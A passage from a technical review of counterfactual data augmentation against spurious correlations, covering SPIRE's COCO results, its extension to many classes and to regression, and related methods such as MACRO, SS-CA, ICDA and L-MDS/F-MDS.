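The rule for runways and streets does not meet the artifact condition, yet it made the classifier rely much less on airplanes. Plumb and colleagues tested how often the prediction changed when they edited an airplane out of a photo. SPIRE lowered that rate from 53% to 14% when they covered the airplane with a grey box, and from 43% to 22% when they painted over it, an edit SPIRE had not used in training. Feature Splitting barely changed either rate. The larger improvement on grey boxes suggests that part of what the network learned was specific to that kind of edit, but the improvement on painted-over airplanes shows that much of it carried over to a different kind.

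In the experiment on the full COCO dataset, they tried to repair all 29 patterns at once. For each affected object, they combined the edited photos for all of its patterns and retrained only the part of the final layer that detects that object. To avoid adding too many edited photos, they also multiplied each pattern's δ by a separately chosen number between 0.1 and 1. As a result, the training data could fall short of independence even where the equation had a usable solution.

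| | Original model | SPIRE | Feature Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision on COCO's own mix | 64.1% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| Balanced average precision, mean of 29 patterns | 46.2% | 47.3% | 44.7% |
| Mean change in average recall gap | – | −14.2% | +9.7% |
| Mean change in average hallucination gap | – | −28.1% | +25.7% |

SPIRE raised balanced average precision by 1.1 points, from 46.2% to 47.3%, but lowered average precision on COCO's original mix of images by 0.4 points. Balanced precision rose for 21 of the 29 patterns, and the gaps shrank for 24. Plumb and colleagues report that the changes in precision are statistically significant, but an improvement this small leaves most of the problem unsolved.

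The mean changes make Feature Splitting look worse than it was on a typical pattern. Its median changes were −5.9% for the recall gap and −6.9% for the hallucination gap, so a few patterns that got much worse must have pulled up the means. It also ran with its default setting, because the tuned setting gave poor results, whereas SPIRE's multiplier was tuned for every pattern. Plumb and colleagues left out subsampling and reweighting, saying that earlier work had found them less effective. Since Idrissi and colleagues found such balancing methods competitive on other benchmarks, a gain of 1.1 points over an unrepaired model doesn't show that editing was worth the extra work.

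The racket model illustrates the average with a single pattern. Plumb and colleagues set the thresholds for the original and repaired models so that each would find 65% of the rackets if half of them had no person nearby. The original model found 44.5% of the rackets without people and 85.5% of those with people. The repaired model found 48.1% and 81.9%, which narrowed the recall gap from 41 points to about 34. Precision rose from 89.5% to 89.8%, but the repaired model still missed more than half of the rackets without people.

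SPIRE's equations partly explain this modest result. Toothbrushes and people are already almost independent in COCO, as are birds and sheep, so δ is close to zero for both pairs and the rule adds almost no photos, however strongly the model relies on the pattern. For forks and dining tables, frisbees and dogs, and dogs and sheep, the limit on δ stops SPIRE well before the two objects become independent. These five pairs are among the nine patterns for which Plumb and colleagues print frequencies, and the other 20 patterns may be different.

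They also tested the repaired models, without further training, on UnRel and SpatialSense, two datasets of photos with objects in unusual contexts. They counted only objects that were Main in one of the 29 patterns. SPIRE raised mean average precision on both datasets, while Feature Splitting had mixed results. On one dataset, the score rose from 20.3% to 20.7% with SPIRE and fell to 18.6% with Feature Splitting. The improvement is again small, but it is useful evidence because neither dataset was built around SPIRE's list of patterns or its definition of balance.

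Plumb and colleagues argue that even a small improvement is notable. They cite a large review of general methods for making image classifiers robust, in which only training on several orders of magnitude more data helped consistently. SPIRE improved results on shifted data without using more natural photos. A generally better model can't explain the improvement, because the score on COCO's own mix fell slightly. Plumb and colleagues suggest that SPIRE works because it targets particular patterns. That would also limit what it can do about patterns nobody has identified or spurious features nobody can edit.

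## From two classes to many

A COCO photo can show a racket, a person and a dog at once, so the classifier predicts separately whether each kind of object is present instead of choosing one. A *multi-label* task like this splits into binary tasks, each with its own four groups. Plumb and colleagues could therefore repair the racket detector by retraining only the part of the final layer that scores rackets, which left the scores for dogs unchanged.

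Other classifiers choose exactly one class from a list. The benchmark *Spawrious* (2023), for example, contains 152,064 computer-generated images of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis, and each breed tends to appear against particular backgrounds. Such classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities that add up to one, so a higher score for "bulldog" lowers the probability of every other breed. An edit that changes the label has to replace the bulldog with another breed, because removing it leaves a photo without a dog, which belongs to none of the four classes. Removing the racket from a photo, by contrast, gives a valid example of "no racket".

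### Balance in a larger table

With K classes and M values of the spurious feature, the table of groups has K rows and M columns. SPIRE's two conditions for the balanced distribution carry over directly:

- Each class keeps its share of the data, so P(class k) stays the same for every k.
- Each value of the feature appears in an equal share of every class, so P(value s | class k) = 1/M for every k and s.

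For rare labels, SPIRE only requires the label and the feature to be independent. In a two-by-two table, independence is a single equation, so one number, δ, was enough. A K-by-M table needs (K − 1)(M − 1) equations, or 9 for four breeds and four backgrounds and 81 for ten of each. One δ generally cannot satisfy them all, so each cell needs its own number of edits.

With K classes, the artifact condition P(Main | Artifact) = 0.5 becomes P(class k | Artifact) = 1/K for every class k. It has the same drawback as before if some classes are rare.

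The artifact problem shrinks as the number of classes grows, at least for background swaps. Suppose every breed has its own usual background and augmentation adds only the missing combinations. A pasted beach then appears with every breed except the one that usually stands on a beach. A model that recognises pasted beaches can therefore rule out one breed, which is enough to determine the label when there are two classes but leaves 99 candidates when there are 100.

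### Choosing what to insert

When the feature has two values, a label-preserving edit can only swap one for the other. With more values, a poor choice of replacement can leave the feature informative. Suppose a dataset has 30 photos of bulldogs on a beach, 30 of dachshunds in a forest and 30 of labradors on a street. If someone makes two edited copies of each photo, and both copies move bulldogs to the forest, dachshunds to the street and labradors to the beach, the place still helps predict the breed.

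| | Beach | Forest | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Dachshund | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Labrador | 60 | 0 | 30 |

A third of the bulldogs are now on a beach, and so are a third of the other dogs. The same is true of dachshunds in forests and labradors on streets, so three separate binary checks would all pass. But two thirds of the dogs on a beach are labradors, and none are dachshunds. Editing each original photo once into each of its two wrong places would have taken the same 180 edits and put 30 photos in every cell of the table of breeds and places. When classes are mutually exclusive, the whole table therefore needs checking, because balancing each class against the rest is not enough.

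Choosing backgrounds is harder in the many-to-many version of Spawrious than in the one-to-one version, where each breed goes with one background. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) explains that in the many-to-many version, bulldogs and dachshunds might both appear equally often in the desert and the jungle, while the other two breeds share two other backgrounds. Moving a bulldog from the desert to the jungle then doesn't help, because both backgrounds are associated with the same two breeds. One edited copy per photo is enough to balance the breeds across backgrounds if every copy gets a background from the other pair. Choosing at random among the three other backgrounds would take three copies per photo. It is better to insert the feature value that is rarest for the example's class, although this requires a feature label for every example.

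Label-changing edits raise the same question about classes, because a bulldog can become any of three other breeds. The table suggests choosing whichever breed is scarcest against the current background. Researchers working with many classes have used other rules:

- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, rewrite short texts to change their class. They choose the new class at random from all those that are neither the correct label nor the model's prediction.
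- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, mask parts of images. They choose a rival class at random from the wrong classes with the highest scores.
- Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023), in *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*, shift a network's internal features towards the other classes, and more strongly towards the classes that the example already resembles.

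Choosing high-scoring wrong classes makes sense for the last two methods, which keep the original label and try to prevent likely mistakes. The same choice could backfire for edits that change the label. A bulldog against the labradors' usual background will probably get a high score for "labrador", but turning it into a labrador would add to a combination of class and background that is already overrepresented.

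Some classes are also easier to rewrite a sentence into than others. Wang and colleagues worked with SIB200, which sorts sentences into seven topics, and TAXI1500, which sorts Bible verses into six classes. Within a pair of classes, the success rates for the two directions differed by an average of 32% on SIB200 and 82% on TAXI1500, in relative terms. They add only the successful rewrites to the training data, so even if targets are chosen evenly, the easier classes get more new examples. Any stock phrasing in those rewrites then becomes evidence for the easier classes. Making more attempts at the hard classes, or discarding some rewrites into the easy ones, would bring the data closer to the artifact condition.

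### Which changes of prediction to count

In a binary task, a prediction can only change to the other class, so SPIRE counts the changes. With many classes, a change is harder to interpret because the model may have relied on the background, or the edit may have damaged the image so badly that the new prediction is arbitrary.

The direction of the change helps separate these explanations. If labradors usually appear in snow, one can put bulldogs in snow, count how many the model now classifies as labradors, and compare that with the count after a similar edit that inserts a background not associated with labradors. This directed count also identifies the combination of breed and background that needs more examples, here bulldogs in snow. Counting every changed prediction is still useful for finding patterns nobody thought to test.

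How often a prediction changes at all can differ greatly from how often it changes to the intended class. Wang and colleagues had language models rewrite texts to change the models' own predictions, and recorded both rates. In one test on English SIB200 sentences, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, changed its prediction 89.0% of the time but reached the intended class only 14.8% of the time. For Gemma3-4B, another small model, the figures were 59.2% and 52.4%. The gap depends on the set-up, since Qwen3-4B's figures in the main evaluation were about 53% and 48% on the same dataset in English. Even so, a cut-off like SPIRE's 40% could select quite different patterns depending on which changes are counted.

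### The cost of filling every cell

Plumb and colleagues do not calculate how the number of edits grows with the number of classes, so the arithmetic below is original. It uses a simplified case with K classes of n examples each and a feature with K values. Each class has a different usual value, which appears in a fraction q of its examples.

1. The usual value accounts for qn examples of each class.
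2. Adding examples cannot make that cell smaller, so the class's other cells must all grow to qn.
3. The class then has K cells of qn examples, or qKn in total.
4. It started with n examples, so it needs qKn − n new ones, which is qK − 1 for every original.

At q = 0.9, this gives 0.8 edited examples per original for 2 classes, 8 for 10 classes and 89 for 100 classes. The two-class figure matches SPIRE's example, in which 200 photos needed 160 edits. ImageNet-100, a set of 130,000 training photos in 100 classes, would need about 11.6 million edited examples. Requiring only independence, and so allowing cells of unequal size, would not reduce the number in this symmetric case.

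If the feature has M values, the same reasoning gives qM − 1 edits per original, whatever the number of classes. Backgrounds need many edits because there are so many possible backgrounds. A task with 100 classes and a feature that is either present or absent would still need only 0.8 edits per original.

Subsampling requires no edits, but it keeps only a fraction K(1 − q)/(K − 1) of the data. A third option keeps the dataset at its original size by discarding examples from the full cells and adding edited examples to the others. This requires q − 1/K edits per original example.

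| Classes and feature values (q = 0.9) | Edits per original, adding only | Data left after subsampling | Edits per original at constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 11% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 89 | 10% | 0.89 |

Subsampling makes the cells too small, although it looks feasible in the table. With 1,300 photos per class, as in ImageNet-100, the 99 unusual values would share 130 photos, or about 1.3 each. Some cells would be empty by chance, so cutting every cell to the size of the smallest would leave no photos. Keeping the dataset at a constant size avoids this, but at 100 classes it discards 89% of the natural photos. If edited pictures are added without discarding any natural photos, the natural ones make up only about 1% of the resulting data. Either way, the model learns mostly from edited pictures, which may reduce its accuracy on natural ones.

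Partial balancing needs far fewer edited copies than full balancing, and the first copies reduce the imbalance most. If each original gets r edited copies, spread evenly over the wrong values, the usual value's share of its class falls from q to q/(1 + r). In the case with 100 classes, a model that looked only at the background would start with 90% accuracy on the training data. One copy per original would reduce this to 45%, and eight copies to 10%. Reaching chance, which is 1%, would take another 81 copies per original. After one copy, however, a background's usual class is still 81 times as likely as any other class, down from 891 times, so the background would still be useful to a model whenever the core feature is hard to see.

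### Methods that make few or no edited copies

The three methods with results on many classes avoid this problem by making one edited copy of an example at a time, or none. None counts the examples in each group, so none is designed to produce a balanced distribution.

Zhou and colleagues make no copies. Their method, implicit counterfactual data augmentation (ICDA), works, like Feature Splitting, on the list of numbers that a network passes to its final layer. In their illustration, a network mistakes a dog in water for a drake because most of the dogs in its training data are on grass. ICDA shifts the dog's numbers in the direction of the drakes' average and keeps the label "dog". Apart from a scaling factor that grows during training, the shift from an example of class y towards class c follows a normal distribution with

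mean α μ_c and covariance Σ_y + α Σ_c,

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of a class's numbers. The strength α is the cosine of the angle between the example's numbers and the final layer's weights for class c, or zero if the cosine is negative. A dog that resembles a drake therefore gets a stronger shift in that direction. The method also assigns more copies to such examples and to small classes.

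The copies exist only in the derivation. Zhou and colleagues let their number grow to infinity and replace the average loss over all of them with a formula that is easier to compute. After some simplification, the loss for one example is

log(1 + Σ exp(f_c − f_y + φ_c)),

where f is the network's score for a class and the sum runs over all the wrong classes. With φ_c = 0, this is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. A larger φ_c forces the network to put the correct class further ahead of class c. The change added between 5% and 7% to training time, with 100 classes as well as with 10.

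ICDA needs no labels for the spurious feature, but this makes it less precise. The average drake differs from the average dog in its bill and feathers as well as its surroundings. Zhou and colleagues intend the shift to preserve core features, but nothing in the formula distinguishes a bill from the water around it.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, ICDA had an error rate of 25.2%, compared with 26.4% for ISDA, an earlier method that shifts features only along directions found within the example's own class. Both used the same network, so shifting towards other classes may explain some of the improvement, although ICDA's loss also has other new terms. The gain was larger on ImageNet-GLT, in a test that changes how common various attributes are within each class. ICDA reached 50.5% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for ISDA and 41.7% for ordinary training. This test comes closer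 to testing spurious patterns with many classes, but it does not measure how much the model relies on any particular feature.

Zhou and colleagues tested named features on four datasets, all with only two classes. ICDA's worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on both Waterbirds and CelebA (celebrity photos), 75.3% on coloured digits and 73.5% on CivilComments (online comments). It beat the best competing method on each dataset by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. The smallest margin was on Waterbirds, where the next-best method was Group DRO.

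Chen and colleagues' Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA) uses masks to train a model to recognise, for example, a swan by its neck or wings even when its head is hidden. The method divides a photo of a goose into regions and picks a rival class such as "coot". It then removes regions one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most favours "coot" over "goose", until the prediction changes or the search reaches its limit. To make a training image, it fills the chosen regions with a mixture of blur, average colour and coarse image content. It keeps the image only if "goose" has lost some of its lead but is still the model's prediction. The image is added to training with the label "goose" and a low weight. The method lengthened training by 54%.

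Chen and colleagues compared SS-CA with ordinary training on sets of 100, 200 and 1,000 classes. They also tested the models on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of objects.

| Training data | Network | Accuracy, ordinary → SS-CA | Accuracy on ImageNet-R, ordinary → SS-CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | CLIP | 89.5% → 92.7% | 60.9% → 68.0% |
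| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-101 | 91.3% → 93.0% | 50.1% → 54.2% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | ResNet-101 | 75.7% → 80.3% | 11.3% → 20.8% |
| ImageNet-1k | CLIP | 71.4% → 77.1% | 31.6% → 49.7% |
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-101 | 79.0% → 78.9% | 36.8% → 38.4% |

Two earlier methods that also mask the regions a model relies on stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary training in all of these comparisons. Of CLIP's 18-point gain on ImageNet-R, only about 3 points came from choosing the right regions, and the rest came from the way SS-CA fills them. Chen and colleagues trained only the final layer of CLIP, at a very low learning rate, so the ordinary model may also have had too little training. Choosing regions badly can lower accuracy. On ImageNet-100, it fell from 89.5% to 89.1% when they chose the regions for counterfactual masks with Grad-CAM, a common but coarse way of locating what a network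 relies on.

None of these tests measures how much a model relies on a specific spurious feature. A drawing of a goose has a different texture from a photo, but it may still show the goose on water. Better accuracy on drawings is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on the water.

In MACRO, Wang and colleagues use a language model to rewrite a sentence automatically so that the model's own prediction moves to another class, for example from sport to health. People have written such edits by hand for a task with three classes. The model makes ten attempts at each sentence, and attempts that reach the intended class with few changes score higher. The model then trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring attempts. To test the rewrites as training data, Wang and colleagues added at most one rewrite per original text and fine-tuned Gemma3-12B, a larger language model,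 in seven languages.

| Training data for Gemma3-12B | SIB200 accuracy | TAXI1500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 92.5% | 76.9% |
| With MACRO's rewrites | 93.1% | 77.2% |
| With rewrites from a model trained only on good examples | 93.0% | 76.6% |
| With rewrites from a prompted model without extra training | 91.8% | 75.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that the prompted model's rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. These are relative changes, equal to 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points. They conclude that augmentation helps only when the rewrites are good enough. The losses fit that conclusion, but the gains are too small to add much support. The step sizes in the accuracies imply about 204 test sentences per language for SIB200 and 111 for TAXI1500. Across all seven languages combined, MACRO's improvement comes to about nine more correct answers on SIB200 and three more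 on TAXI1500.

They tested only general accuracy, on texts from the same source as the training data. As with SPIRE on COCO, this accuracy can fall even when a repair works, so a small change in it doesn't show whether the rewrites reduced reliance on a spurious feature.

MACRO and SS-CA also share a weakness as repairs for spurious patterns, because both use the model's own predictions to check the edits. If a model relies on the word "stadium" to identify texts about sport, adding that word to a health story may change its prediction to "sport". The story would then pass MACRO's check and enter the training data with that label, which would strengthen the pattern. In SS-CA, a mask could hide the goose and leave the water. If the model still predicted "goose" because of the water, the image would pass the check and train the model to keep relying on the water. Neither paper measures how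 often this happens. Human checks of a sample of edits would help catch it, but Wang and colleagues did no human evaluation.

### Testing a named feature with more than two classes

Spawrious is better suited to this question because its creators controlled which backgrounds appear with which breeds. Both versions have three difficulty levels. The test images combine breeds and backgrounds differently from the training images, so relying on the background lowers even average accuracy. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* reports average accuracy, for comparison with earlier work, and worst-group accuracy, though its method does not use counterfactual examples.

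*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) applies label-preserving edits to this kind of problem. It uses Spawrious and a new many-to-many dataset, Spurious Vehicles, in which each class appears equally often against two backgrounds during training and the test set swaps the associations. Finding the object to keep is now fairly easy in images like these. For one of the methods it compares, the paper used SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, to find the dogs in Spawrious, and SAM3 failed on fewer than 0.1% of the images. The paper also found that the many-to-many groups described in the original Spawrious paper differ from those in the official code, so published results for that version may not all refer to the same task.

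Four breeds are still far from 100 classes, and larger tables make it harder to measure accuracy in the worst group. With 100 classes and 100 backgrounds, there are 10,000 groups, so SPIRE's minimum of 30 test photos per group would mean 300,000 photos. Even then, a model with a true accuracy of 90% in every group would almost certainly score 67% or less in at least one of them by chance. A more practical measure is to compare each class's accuracy on its usual background with its accuracy on all other backgrounds combined. This needs only 200 groups, or 6,000 photos.

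## Continuous labels

*Regression* is the task of predicting a number on a scale, such as an age, temperature or run time. SPIRE's rules depend on group sizes, but hardly any two photos share an exact temperature, so almost every group would hold one photo or none. Balance still means that the labels have the same distribution at every value of the spurious feature, but it is harder to tell which examples are missing.

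Cutting a continuous scale into bins and treating each bin as a class causes problems at any bin width. UTKFace, a set of face photos, has 17,620 training images of people aged 1 to 116 from five ethnic groups. One-year bins would give 580 groups with an average of about 30 photos each, and some would be empty. Ten-year bins would give only 60 groups but could hide an imbalance. If one ethnic group's photos in the bin for 21 to 30 mostly show people of 22 and another's show people of 29, ethnicity still helps to predict age after the bins are balanced. Treating bins as classes also ignores their order. If a boundary falls between 30 and 31, the method treats those ages as no more alike than 30 and 90, although photos of 30-year-olds are good evidence about what 31-year-olds look like.

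### Errors that grow with distance

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this problem Deep Spurious Regression in *Shortcut to Nowhere*. A network has to learn to predict a number from training data in which the label correlates with a spurious feature and some combinations of the two are rare or absent. The test data cover all combinations evenly.

To compare this with classification, they built two matched tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the digits on red, blue or green backgrounds. In the first task, the label was the digit, from 1 to 9. In the second, every image showed a 2, and the label was its angle of rotation. Each colour appeared mostly with one part of the label range, and the colours had the same training distributions in both tasks. Outside a colour's usual digits, the classifier's errors were almost all-or-nothing, however far away the digit was. The regression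 model's error grew smoothly with distance from the colour's usual angles.

Part of this contrast probably comes from the images rather than the type of label. A 2 at 50° looks much more like a 2 at 45° than a 5 looks like a 4. Dividing the angles into nine classes would have been a closer comparison, because both models would have seen the same images.

The number of training images in a group also predicts its error poorly. In a separate four-colour version, each colour had 450 training images in its own 45° range and 50 in each of the other three. Groups with no training images had an average error of 13.5°, slightly below the 15.3° for groups with only a few. Weighting each group by its own count would not account for any help it gets from neighbouring groups.

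### Smoothing the weights in two directions

Xu and colleagues therefore weight each training example by how common similar examples are. One of their datasets has photos of the sky, with the temperature as the label and the camera as the spurious feature. For each camera a, they estimate how common temperatures near y are, so that photos taken at 14° and 16° also count towards 15°. If p_a(y) is this smoothed density, the first weight is

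w₁ = 1 / p_a(y)^α,

where α controls how much extra weight rare temperatures get.

The second weight borrows information from other cameras. It uses bins, but only for counting. If n(b, a) is the number of photos from camera a in temperature bin b, the smoothed count and the weight are

ñ(b, a) = Σ K(a, a′) n(b, a′) and w₂ = 1 / ñ(b, a)^α.

The sum runs over all cameras a′, including a. K(a, a′) is larger for more similar cameras, and its values for each camera a add up to one. During training, the absolute error on each photo has weight w₁ × w₂.

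For example, suppose camera A has 4 photos taken near freezing, B has 100 and C has none, and α is one half. Without smoothing, the second weight for A's photos would be 1/√4, or 0.5. If A is similar to B, with K values of 0.45 for A itself, 0.40 for B and 0.15 for C, the smoothed count is 41.8 and the weight falls to 0.15. If A is instead similar to C, and the values for B and C are swapped, the count is 16.8 and the weight is 0.24. Rare photos thus get less extra weight when a similar camera covers the same temperatures.

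The two versions of the method differ in how they measure similarity:

- L-MDS (label multi-dimensional scaling) compares the cameras' label distributions. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that one camera's temperatures would have to move to match the other's. This needs only the training labels, so L-MDS calculates it once, before training.
- F-MDS (feature multi-dimensional scaling) compares the network's average internal features for each camera. These change as the network learns, so F-MDS recalculates the distances at regular intervals.

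Both then place the cameras as points on a plane, preserving the distances between them as closely as possible, and turn the distances into K with a bell-shaped curve. The curve's width is the median distance between cameras, which makes the smoothing broad. For any given camera, a photo from another camera at the median distance counts 61% as much as one of its own. With the dataset's 47 cameras, a typical camera's own photos therefore get only a few percent of the total weight in its smoothed count.

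### Gains in sparse regions, losses in dense ones

Xu and colleagues tested the methods on faces (UTKFace), webcam photos (SkyFinder), satellite images (PovertyMap) and computer programs (CodeNet). The table shows the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and true numbers, for ordinary training and for their best method overall.

| Dataset and method | Label; spurious feature | Overall error | Groups with over 100 training examples | Groups with under 20 | Best rival overall |
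|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, F-MDS | Age in years; ethnic group | 7.39 → 7.22 | 4.34 → 4.65 | 7.19 → 6.71 | LDS, 7.23 |
| SkyFinder, L-MDS | Temperature in °C; camera | 3.68 → 3.54 | 2.27 → 2.38 | 4.49 → 4.17 | RnC, 3.49 |
| PovertyMap, L-MDS | Poverty index; country | 0.504 → 0.486 | 0.256 → 0.271 | 0.494 → 0.467 | Group DRO, 0.492 |
| CodeNet, L-MDS | Run time in ms; programming language | 268.7 → 243.4 | 165.4 → 163.7 | 529.8 → 440.2 | Square-root weighting, 248.2 |

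Overall improvements range from 2% to 9%, and simpler methods achieve much of the same gain. LDS (label distribution smoothing) smooths along the label scale and ignores the spurious feature, yet it comes within 0.01 years of F-MDS on faces. RnC (Rank-N-Contrast), which trains a network to arrange its internal features in the order of the labels, beats both new methods on SkyFinder. On CodeNet, weighting examples by the inverse square root of their frequency gives about 20 of the 25 milliseconds gained. Run times follow a bell curve in the training set but are uniformly distributed in the test set, so much of that gain may come from correcting the distribution of run times rather than their link with language.

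The result on faces also depends on the settings. The 7.22 years comes from the best of the 12 settings that Xu and colleagues report for F-MDS, and only five of the 12 beat ordinary training. They describe the results as stable, and all 12 do lie between 7.22 and 7.46 years, but that range is wider than the improvement over ordinary training.

The methods help most where data are scarce, and they tend to reduce accuracy somewhat where data are plentiful. On faces, the error in the largest groups rose by 0.31 years, more than the overall gain. On CodeNet, L-MDS slightly lowered the average error in large groups, but raised the error in the worst of them from 228.7 to 257.7 ms. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and also that their methods require knowing the spurious feature of every training example.

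L-MDS and F-MDS reweight existing examples rather than adding counterfactual ones, so any improvement in an empty group has to come from what the network learns from other groups. In one test, Xu and colleagues removed some age ranges from the face data. F-MDS lowered the error from 13.5 to 12.0 years inside the gaps, and from 25.7 to 20.9 years beyond the ends of the remaining range. Edited examples could fill such gaps if someone could label them correctly.

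### Edits that keep the number

Label-preserving edits work for continuous labels just as they do in classification. A digit at 50° stays at 50° when its background changes from red to blue. Copying every digit onto each of the other backgrounds removes the need for bins, because every colour then has the same set of angles, so colour and angle are exactly independent. This would take 7,200 edits for the 2,400 training images in the four-colour dataset. Filling only the scarce ranges would take 4,800 edits, but would again require deciding which angles are scarce for each colour.

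SPIRE's test for spurious patterns needs a small change for continuous labels. Almost any edit shifts a numerical prediction slightly, so counting changed predictions would flag nearly everything. A better test would measure how far and in which direction the prediction moves when the background changes.

Some features in the four datasets can't be edited without changing the label. Translating a program from C++ into Python, for example, usually makes it slower, so the old run time would be the wrong label. Language is spurious here only in the sense that its usual link with run time may not hold in the test data. The correct label is unusually easy to get for programs, because one can run the translated version and time it.

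Researchers have added altered faces to regression data, though with broader aims than countering spurious patterns. *Visual Data Augmentation through Learning* (2018) added about 6,000 slightly altered faces, presumably with their original age labels, to the training part of a set of 16,000. The error in predicted age fell from 11.4 to 10.3 years. *Deep Neural Network Augmentation* (2018) added synthesised faces to datasets with continuous scores for emotion and reported improvements in every age group. Both results suggest generated faces can help regression, but neither shows that a model relied less on a particular spurious feature.

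### Edits that move the number by a known amount

Label-changing edits are more demanding. In classification, an edit only has to turn one class into another, and it doesn't matter how far past the boundary it goes. In regression, the new label is

y′ = y + Δ,

so whoever makes the edit has to know Δ, the size of its effect on the label.

For a rotated digit, Δ is known almost exactly. Rotating a 2 on a red background from 20° to 110° adds 90° to the label and creates a kind of example that is rare among the red training images. The background is a plain colour, so rotation leaves it unchanged. Any slant in the original handwriting also stays, so the new label is about as accurate as the old one.

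For a face, Δ is uncertain. A generator may aim to add 20 years, but people age at different rates, and a generated face has no true age to check against. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025) fits curves that relate the strength of an edit to the target age, but a curve that is right on average can be wrong for a particular face. *AgeBooth* (2025), another method for making faces older or younger, reports average errors between 4.6 and 10.4 years at a target age of 15, depending on the training photos. It also notes that a leading age estimator is off by 3.65 years on average, which limits how well anyone can check the results. Even the smallest of the reported errors, 4.6 years, is about 27 times the improvement that F-MDS made on UTKFace.

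Random errors in Δ partly cancel out over many edited faces, but systematic errors do not. Errors that differ between groups are the worst for this purpose. If a generator adds 20 years to faces from one ethnic group but only 15 to faces from another, and every copy gets a label 20 years higher, the model learns a new spurious pattern, that people in the second group are older than they look. Checking the faces with an age estimator would not reliably prevent this, because the estimator may have the same bias.

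When nobody knows Δ, a model can estimate it. Mohebbi, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression*, do this for tables of data, such as house prices. They first train a model g and calculate its residual for each example, the true label minus the prediction. They then randomly change selected features and set the new label to the model's prediction for the edited example plus the old residual:

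y′ = g(x′) + (y − g(x)).

This equals y + Δ, where g(x′) − g(x) estimates Δ. For example, if a bidding war raised the price of a house, the edited copy with a different garage keeps the extra amount. The method selects features that appear unrelated to the residuals, because the residual should stay the same after the edit.

On nine datasets, this lowered the mean squared error by an average of 22.9% for a small neural network and 6.4% for XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees. Moving the label helped on all three datasets where Mohebbi and colleagues also tried keeping the old one. The neural network's error fell by 39% to 58% with the new label, while the change with the old label ranged from a 12% reduction to a 1% increase.

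Mohebbi and colleagues aimed to make the most of small datasets, however, and their method could preserve a spurious pattern because Δ comes from a model trained on the same data. Suppose houses with finished garages tend to be in expensive neighbourhoods, and the dataset doesn't record the neighbourhood. The model will overestimate how much a finished garage adds to the price, and the edited houses' prices will include the same error. Mohebbi and colleagues warn about such hidden causes and try to exclude the affected features. But the residuals of a well-fitted model average zero at every value of its inputs, even when a hidden cause has distorted its estimates, so checking for correlation with the residuals cannot detect the distortion. It would be safer to estimate Δ from outside the training data, for example by comparing prices before and after renovations.

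Blending existing examples doesn't require knowing Δ, but it may not break the link between the label and the spurious feature. Mixup averages pairs of inputs and their labels, and *C-Mixup* (2022) adapts it to regression by favouring pairs with similar labels. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) compared the two on rotated pictures of clothing whose colour was correlated with the rotation angle in training but not in testing. C-Mixup did worse than ordinary mixup. The paper suggests that pairing similar labels may let the model learn the link between colour and angle, since pictures with similar angles tend to have similar colours.

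## Spurious features that are not single, labelled objects

A person next to a tennis racket is a convenient spurious feature because it has a name, an outline and only two values, present and absent. SPIRE needs the name to specify what to test, the outline to edit the photo, and the two values to calculate how many edits to make in each group. Other spurious features lack one or more of these. Depending on what is missing, the method may first fail at identifying the pattern, editing the examples or balancing the groups.

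### Attributes without an outline

SPIRE only adds and removes objects, so editing is the first step to fail when the spurious feature is colour, blur or texture. Some attributes affect the whole image. *SpurBreast* (2025), a collection of breast MRI scans for studying spurious patterns, includes one dataset that links the label to the scanner's magnetic field strength and another that links it to vertical alignment. Shifting a scan up or down is easy, but making it look as if it came from a different scanner would mean changing the whole image without altering any sign of disease.

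Some edits work in only one direction. Software can blur a sharp photo, but it can't reliably restore detail that blur has destroyed. Suppose 90 of the 100 photos in class A are blurred and 90 of the 100 in class B are sharp. If edits worked both ways, adding 80 sharpened copies to class A and 80 blurred copies to class B would give each class 90 blurred and 90 sharp photos. With blurring alone, class B has to match class A's ratio of nine blurred photos to one sharp, which takes 800 blurred copies of its 90 sharp photos. Blurring all 100 sharp photos across both classes and discarding the originals takes far fewer edits and makes blur useless for predicting the class, but the model then never trains on a sharp photo.

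### Using another model to find the feature

Some features do occupy a region of the image, but nobody has outlined it. Plumb and colleagues' SPIRE-EM uses an external model to find the region. They tested it on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photos in which brightly coloured stickers go with benign lesions. Their sticker finder works in four steps:

1. It divides each photo into small segments and records each segment's average colour.
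2. It sorts those colours into nine clusters.
3. A person looks at a few photos from each cluster and marks the clusters that represent stickers.
4. A simple classifier assigns every segment to one of the nine clusters.

The finder detects stickers with 86.7% recall and 99.0% precision. Some copies meant to be sticker-free will therefore still show a sticker, but the edits will rarely damage the lesion.

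SPIRE-EM raised balanced average precision from 71.0% to 76.4% and shrank the recall gap by 20.5%. ISIC has too few malignant lesions with stickers to measure accuracy in that group, so Plumb and colleagues used edited images for it. They warn that this may affect both results. If the test edits resemble the training edits, the comparison favours SPIRE-EM.

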